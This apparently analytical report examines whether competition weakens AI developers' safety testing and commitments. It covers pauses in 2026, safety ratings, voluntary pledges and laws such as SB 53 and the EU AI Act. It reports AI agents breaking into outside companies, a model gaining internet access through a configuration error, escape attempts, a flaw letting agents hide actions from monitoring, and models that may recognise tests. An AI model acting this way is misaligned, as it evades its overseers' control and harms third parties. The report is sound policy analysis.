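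AI models can harm both their customers and third parties. A business loses money when a model gives it bad financial advice, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Making safety more visible would not be enough to address harm to third parties, because customers would still have little reason to pay to prevent it.

Some customers will even prefer the less safe product, as the drivers did. A security researcher whose legitimate request a model refuses may switch to a competitor that refuses less. That pressure is useful when the refusal was a mistake. But a criminal making the same request will also prefer the more lenient model, and a developer can't always tell the two apart. Competition then rewards developers for weakening a safeguard, whether or not it was excessive.

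### Whether an accident ends the firm

At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a large (1,000-megawatt) nuclear reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. A company that sells at market prices bears that loss itself, while a regulated utility could expect its prices to cover much of its costs. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market therefore have an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

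An AI developer also loses sales if it has to withdraw a model, but unlike a reactor's owner, it can often keep selling the previous version while it makes repairs. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, Hausman's result is most relevant to faults that interrupt business and has little relevance to disasters whose losses would far exceed the company's assets.

A bank that expects high profits for years has a lot to lose by failing, so it has a reason to lend carefully. New competitors reduce those future profits, which can weaken that reason. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin tested this in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), using the gradual removal of American rules that had kept banks out of other states. The change exposed some banks to new competitors earlier or more strongly than others. Greater exposure lowered banks' profits and made them riskier.

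Martin Goetz also used the removal of barriers between states in *Competition and Bank Stability* (2018), but reached the opposite conclusion. He found that banks became more stable as markets opened, because their profitability and loan quality improved. The two studies measure exposure to competition differently, and the dispute remains open. Competition could both force badly run banks to improve and make survival less valuable to them.

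Leading AI developers expect large future profits, so they have something to lose. A developer that expects to fall out of the leading group has less to lose and may take bigger risks to stay in it. The banking evidence therefore suggests looking at each developer's finances as well as the number of competitors. A new entrant that is short of money could be more dangerous than a well-funded one.

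### Whether the inspector is independent

In New York, the garages that inspect vehicles also want the drivers' custom. The state audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, after which it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues still found the effect of competition in data that included that year. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles that the change should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. The stricter limit did much less than it appeared to, because the same inspectors applied it.

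Credit ratings have a similar weakness, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third large agency entered the market and that the added competition made them less informative.

AI developers do much of their own safety testing, and they can usually decide which outsiders may test a model and for how long. An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access has a reason to avoid offending it, much as a garage avoids offending its customers. More evaluators would not solve this if developers could choose the most lenient. A public body could instead assign evaluators, or pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

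Public inspectors can also come under pressure, as American drug approval shows. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the most serious type of safety warning.

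Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Drugs with more problems may take longer to review, which could explain some of the difference. But in that case, drugs approved after the deadline should also have had more problems, and those drugs were in the comparison group.

The study compared reviews with and without an imminent deadline, so it doesn't show whether drug regulation is worthwhile. It can, however, inform the design of an approval rule for AI. Developers release new models within days of one another, and they would press an authority to decide quickly. If a model counted as approved whenever the authority missed its deadline, staff would have to finish on time whatever they had found. Letting them extend the review for a stated reason would reduce that pressure,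 but it would also slow releases.

### Harms without precedent

Researchers could study these industries because the outcomes they measured were common. Thousands of people have heart attacks every year, and garages test millions of cars. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. If five developers had each operated for three years without causing one, and their risks were independent and constant, we could rule out with 95% confidence only an annual risk above about 18% for each developer. An annual risk of 5% would be intolerable, but would still quite often produce the same record.

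Nuclear regulators face a version of this problem, since serious reactor accidents are very rare. They use smaller failures as warnings, and most of the safety indicators that economists can compare track such failures. This works if small and large accidents have the same causes. Engineers know in some detail how a failed pump can contribute to a meltdown, but AI researchers are much less sure which minor incidents would precede a catastrophe. An AI agent's escape from a test environment is a plausible warning sign, but if a model could recognise a test, the absence of such incidents would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

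A reactor also keeps roughly the same design for decades, so its operator can learn from experience. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may have abilities the old one lacked. In that case, a buyer or regulator can infer less from years of safe use of earlier models than they could from a power plant's record.

Later teams in the protein race produced better versions of many structures and recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, at around $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI developer can likewise repair or withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that others have downloaded. Some of the harms researchers fear would also leave nobody able to redo the work.

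## What AI developers have done under competition

Nobody can yet measure how often AI causes catastrophes, but there is some evidence of how hard developers try to prevent them. Developers publish safety policies and announce delays, and their employees sometimes talk to reporters. A company's own document is strong evidence of what the company decided, but weaker evidence of why. Named witnesses risk their reputations if they are wrong, while anonymous ones may know more but make claims that outsiders can't check. In some cases nobody has given a reason for a decision, and outsiders can only infer from its timing that competition played a part.

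### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its most powerful models. Testers had days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarised the report. Some researchers at the company said it no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

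The main evidence comes from an anonymous tester who called the change reckless and still worked on OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name, but his remark that the companies were "all in a rush" was about the industry, not particular tests. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety and relied on automated tools and on tests of nearly finished models.

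OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, was published the same month and supports part of this account. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models "more often than ever" and needed tests that could keep up. Every new frontier model would go through automated tests. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, would follow when an internal committee asked for them. OpenAI attributed the faster releases to being able to improve a model's reasoning with less training than before, and did not mention rivals at that point.

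Shorter tests are not necessarily worse. OpenAI expected most releases to reuse safeguards it had already built and tested, so a week spent on an update might build on months of earlier work. But automated tests can detect only dangers that somebody thought of in advance, and experts have little time to find others in a few days. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests, but much weaker evidence that its models became less safe as a result or that competition was the reason.

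### Policies that depend on rivals

In the same framework, OpenAI reserved the right to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's release. If another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

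OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with an attack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 of them. If an equally capable rival model helps anyone who asks, those 90 can use it instead, and the safeguards prevent almost nothing. OpenAI could then relax them with little added risk to the public and stop refusing some legitimate customers. The argument fails if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain, or if the rival soon fixes it. The condition about overall risk is therefore important, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

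The conditions would prevent such a race, because a developer that must stay more protective than its rival can't undercut it. But the least careful developer could still pull the others down to just above its own level of protection. In its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal committee also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not apply the three conditions to those decisions.

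Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause since then. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards and planned for it, but not that OpenAI has weakened them in response.

Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it revised that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it will delay development and release as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the text quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This is the clearest evidence of competitive reasoning so far, because the commitment explicitly depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

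The clause resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader that knows its rival's capability takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic's promise to delay is likewise strongest when it faces the least competitive pressure. By October 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, so by that measure it had no lead and the promise did not bind it.

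The case for such a clause is that if an equally advanced but less careful rival would continue regardless, a developer that stops does not prevent the dangerous model from being built and gives up its chance to build a safer one. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race for a similar reason. But the argument holds only if the rival would not slow down too, and a developer that has announced it won't wait gives its rivals less reason to slow down.

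Anthropic's restraint in another area had just benefited a rival. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The refusal also brought Anthropic customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. But unlike this refusal, a decision to extend a safety test by a month isn't visible to the public.

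By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached defined danger levels, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the companies had created this competitive pressure themselves by resisting laws that would have bound all of them.

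### Pauses and delays in 2026

Despite these weaker promises, several developers slowed down during 2026, and none of them waited for a formal agreement with its rivals.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws | General release; a version with safeguards followed in June | News reports |
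| OpenAI, August | A break-in by its agents, and signs that its Astra model was a severe cybersecurity risk | Some training, for two weeks; the largest planned training run, until 28 August | Company statements |
| Anthropic, August | Probably break-ins by its models during faulty tests | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Company statement; the trigger is an inference |
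| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model; length unclear | Statement by its chief executive |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | Company statement |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted limits | The planned release of that model | Company statement; the trigger comes from a press report |

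In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and on 18 August it announced a pause in some of its training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

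OpenAI said stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays". It extended its monitoring of models that use tools, which increased the computing power needed to run them by about 20%. Staff were expected to stop any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said training runs would have to wait until they met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

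OpenAI may simply have been following its earlier policy. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company was rewriting that policy in August 2026. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The company was therefore drafting stricter requirements that one of its most valuable products had yet to meet, and it also judged whether the product met them.

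OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also suspended its own staff's use of its frontier models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which implies that it began on 20 September.

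OpenAI spent part of those 11 days letting teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and some ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training. In a trial review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The pause led to improvements, but outsiders can't tell whether it was long enough.

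OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, the company confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, so the public waited at most two months longer for a new flagship model.

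NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes how Anthropic gave only a few trusted organisations access to Mythos in April. In June, the American government restricted Mythos for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic did not choose this restriction, so it is not evidence of the company's restraint. Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

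Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the company's delay in launching Muse while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had a reason to emphasise the delay, because it supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves.

These cases are evidence against the strong claim that any developer that slows down alone will fall behind. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, yet it had not fallen behind by October. A few weeks may matter less than developers fear, or OpenAI may have lost little ground because Anthropic was also holding back. Siegler compared the situation in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when all the drivers slow down, though he noted that the developers had no formal agreement. But the PYMNTS headline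 *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as speeding up.

Most of the triggers were failures that could also hurt the developer. A company whose agents break into other businesses can expect lawsuits, lost customers and government attention. The pauses are weaker evidence of what developers would do if the danger fell mainly on outsiders and had not yet caused an embarrassing accident. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos is the best evidence for that kind of restraint, because Anthropic was responding to the model's abilities rather than to an accident.

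### Safety ratings of leaders and laggards

The Future of Life Institute's index compares the safety practices of nine developers. Seven specialists graded the developers on evidence about 37 indicators in six areas, drawn from public documents and a survey of the companies. The indicators had no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the specialists' grades. An overall score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. In the table, "risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and "existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

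| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 (D−) | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 (D−) | F | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | No |
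| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

The six companies with less capable models score worse, averaging 0.75 compared with 2.3 for the three with the most capable models. This fits the formal models in which weaker teams take fewer precautions because they can't otherwise win, but not the idea that leading the race makes a developer the most careless.

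Lagging developers' grades moved in different directions, however. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose from D to D+, while xAI's and DeepSeek's fell from D to F. OpenAI's grade also fell, from C+ to C. Some of these differences may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators for safety incidents and military use and gained a new reviewer.

The gap between the leading companies and the rest may have other causes. The leading companies can afford larger safety teams, and they may need them more because their models are more dangerous. The index applies the same standards to every company, so a developer with a less capable model loses marks for skipping a test that might have found no danger.

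Disclosure also affects the scores. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places. Not answering can't fully explain their low scores, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that does not disclose its practices, and it can't verify what companies report about themselves. Mistral objected that the method did not suit developers of open models.

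The choice of indicators also reflects a view about policy. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that prohibition and still test its models carefully.

A good rating also did not prevent a serious failure. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its July report, on evidence collected up to 3 June. Later that month OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The reviewers had identified a related weakness. Their report advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, rather than afterwards.

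No company in the index received an A in any area, and the best grade for existential safety was a D+. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that the race for capabilities "has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with adequate safeguards. His judgment is informed, but the index does not measure competitive pressure, so it cannot test his view. Even a perfect ranking could not show whether competition makes every developer less safe than it would otherwise be.

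### Why the cause is hard to establish

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and all of them have close rivals, so frontier AI has no comparison group like the publicly funded laboratories in Hill and Stein's study of protein research.

Comparing one company at different times does not isolate the effect of competition. OpenAI faced stronger competition in 2025 than in 2023, but it also had more experience, better automated tests and a method of improving its models in smaller steps, any of which could shorten safety testing. Testing could also become shorter because a developer wants to save money, even if it has no rivals, or because its culture changes, for instance after cautious employees leave.

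Siegler relays cynics' suspicions that developers paused for reasons other than safety: to make it harder for others to catch up, to slow their spending before selling shares to the public, or because they had run out of computing power. In the last two cases, developers would give up little by pausing. OpenAI's conduct in August only partly fits those explanations, because a company that just wanted to save money or chips would be unlikely to add 20% to the computing cost of the models it monitors. But developers concerned about safety can act on that concern more easily when a delay also saves money, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

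Uneven disclosure also distorts the record. Companies have good reason to announce a pause, because it makes them look responsible, but a shortened test usually becomes public only if an unhappy employee reveals it. Companies that disclose little may not appear in reports of either. Comparing the number of known pauses with the number of known shortcuts therefore doesn't show which is more common.

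The policy clauses avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic explicitly made its promise to delay depend on having a significant lead over its rivals. This is direct evidence that competition weakened a commitment, but not that Anthropic then tested its models less thoroughly. The restraint of several developers in 2026 shows that companies can act more cautiously than their promises require.

Better data could help distinguish between some of the explanations for shorter tests. If competition is the reason, tests should be shortest when a rival is about to release a model or has just done so. If automation is the reason, tests should have become shorter regardless of what rivals were doing, and users should not be finding more serious faults after release. A researcher would need each test's start and end dates, the staff and computing power it used, and a record of later faults. Carpenter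 and his colleagues had similar information about drug approvals. The three flagship releases of November 2026 would be a good place to start.

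## What voluntary commitments, disclosure laws and audits have changed

Since 2023, governments have tried to get developers to do more for safety, first by collecting public promises and later by passing laws on safety plans, accident reports and inspection. The number of developers that complied is not enough to judge these measures, because a company may promise, or a law may require, something the company was already doing.

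### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what each model could do, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The government set no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance.

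*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

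Companies did best where they had another reason to comply or had little to do. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises them. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a government consortium, but only seven got credit for a forum that shared information about risks. Scores for protecting model weights averaged 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights well but keep the details secret for security.

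The study can't show what the commitments caused because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were simply closer to the promises.

The next set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The frameworks were due by the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety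 Policies Plus* (2025).

Eight of the 20 companies had still not published a framework by November 2025. But the promise to publish by a set date seems to have prompted others that had no framework to produce one. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, but more than half of those counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared in 2025. xAI released a draft on the first day of the Paris summit.

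The documents promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing. A company could therefore formally keep its Seoul promise and still decide for itself, when the time came, whether it had reached the limit.

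Some safety reports also came late. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in a version it called experimental, and it published its first report on the model about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer, and neither company faced a penalty.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control. The company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

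The Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by involving auditors and boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The four promises have no deadline and do not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

Each company can also pick its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so it has the same weakness as New York's emissions tests, in which garages depended on the drivers whose cars they inspected. The auditor also assesses only whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so a company whose controls are weak by design could pass.

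The steps taken since the Accord have been mostly administrative. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As of early December, no signatory appears to have published an audit under the Accord. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

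The White House had already set up government reviews of frontier models before their release, under a voluntary programme that Trump ordered in June. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days for each review. The signed version gave it 30, after the industry objected, as PPC Land reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026). A mandatory review would delay every developer slightly without any of them losing its position, but developers can avoid the delay if the review is voluntary.

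### Binding duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of the laws now in force. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

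The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

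A code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The Act still requires a company that hasn't signed to show by other means that it manages its risks.

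The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 24th, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In some, it asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish had by then applied to new models for a year, although the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

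These gaps show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee disclosure, particularly before anyone can enforce it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that a developer may rationally stay silent about its training data because a summary could help copyright owners sue, and the penalty for silence may be smaller than the penalty for what the summary reveals. The same could apply to safety, since a developer that reports a dangerous test result gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger.

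*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their safety incidents. Under a purely voluntary system, the companies could have ignored those questions. No fine under the rules for general-purpose AI appears to have become public by early December, so it is too early to know how the AI Office will use its powers.

There is also little evidence so far that the new duties have kept frontier models out of Europe. Meta withheld some Llama models from Europe in 2024, and Apple delayed its AI features there, but both decisions came before the duties on general-purpose models applied. Meta's dispute was mainly over data protection, and Apple's was mainly over competition rules.

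### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

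SB 53 turns part of the voluntary system into law. Publishing a safety report weeks after a release, as Google and xAI did in 2025, could now lead to a fine. But developers still write their own frameworks and do most of their own testing. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits. The governor vetoed it, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

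California's definition of a critical safety incident may leave out some of the events regulators most need to hear about. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's safety controls. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so whether the law required a report depends largely on whether the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should apply the law, says the state still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

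Employees could fill some of these gaps, but the law gives whistleblowers limited protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed that protection. It now mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who notices a skipped test may not qualify.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. All of them rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet. The Illinois law, SB 315, is also too recent to have a track record.

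In 2026, California lawmakers separately took up the lack of audits. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered. Neither version would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. In November, the state proposed placing independent monitors inside the laboratories, which would fill that gap.

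### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Six of the revisions he traced came before SB 53 took effect and six came after. His counts add up as follows:

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
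| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes the developer did not clearly announce | 60% | 67% |

The last row leaves out xAI, which published no account of its changes in either period.

Developers weakened existing commitments about as often after the law as before it, but they added more than twice as many new ones. The law may have prompted some of the additions, since it lists subjects that a framework must cover. However, there were so few revisions that one company can change the comparison. Meta alone made 57 of the 121 additions. Anthropic, under the same law, weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments in its February revision, strengthened only 4 and added 26.

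The counts also depend on Zhu's judgment. He classified the changes with the help of language models, and no second person independently checked his decisions. The models' classifications often differed from his on whether a developer had fully announced a change, but mostly matched his on which changes weakened a commitment.

Anthropic's documents provide clearer evidence that SB 53 had an effect. In December 2025, just before the law came into force, Anthropic introduced a separate compliance framework in which it promises, in almost the same words as the statute, to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against them. It also moved its commitments on security audits into this framework and didn't mention that when it explained the February revision.

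xAI revised its framework in June 2026 and, by Zhu's count, weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments. He found no published explanation. SB 53 requires one for a "material modification", a term it does not define, and Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. No penalty appears to have followed. Under SB 53, the attorney general could take the dispute to court, whereas before the law it would have been an argument about a broken promise. But a judge would have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself.

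Developers therefore have a reason to write vague commitments, because a precise promise is easier to break. But the law can't be the main cause of the weakening. Before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments made them weaker, compared with 72% afterwards.

### Whether these rules can make a developer slow down

None of the American measures requires a developer to delay a dangerous model. Brookings describes SB 53 as a choice of transparency over limits on capability. The measures differ mainly in what a regulator could do to a developer that goes ahead anyway:

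| Measure | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Can the enforcer keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, Seoul commitments, White House Accord | Nobody | None | No |
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| AI Act (European Union) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in Europe |

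At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If the payoffs in the two-developer example are in billions of dollars, rushing is worth an extra $1 billion, and a $1 million fine would take away a thousandth of that. A fine that small can't change the decision by itself, although a public lawsuit might do more damage to the company's reputation.

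The maximum European fine is large enough to influence a developer's decisions. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. In the example, a developer facing this fine would stop rushing if it thought the chance of being fined was above two thirds. A smaller chance might be enough if the company also feared losing access to European customers. But the fine can deter rushing only if rushing breaks a rule. Providers have to reduce serious risks, and a developer that can argue its tests were adequate has not broken that rule by running them quickly.

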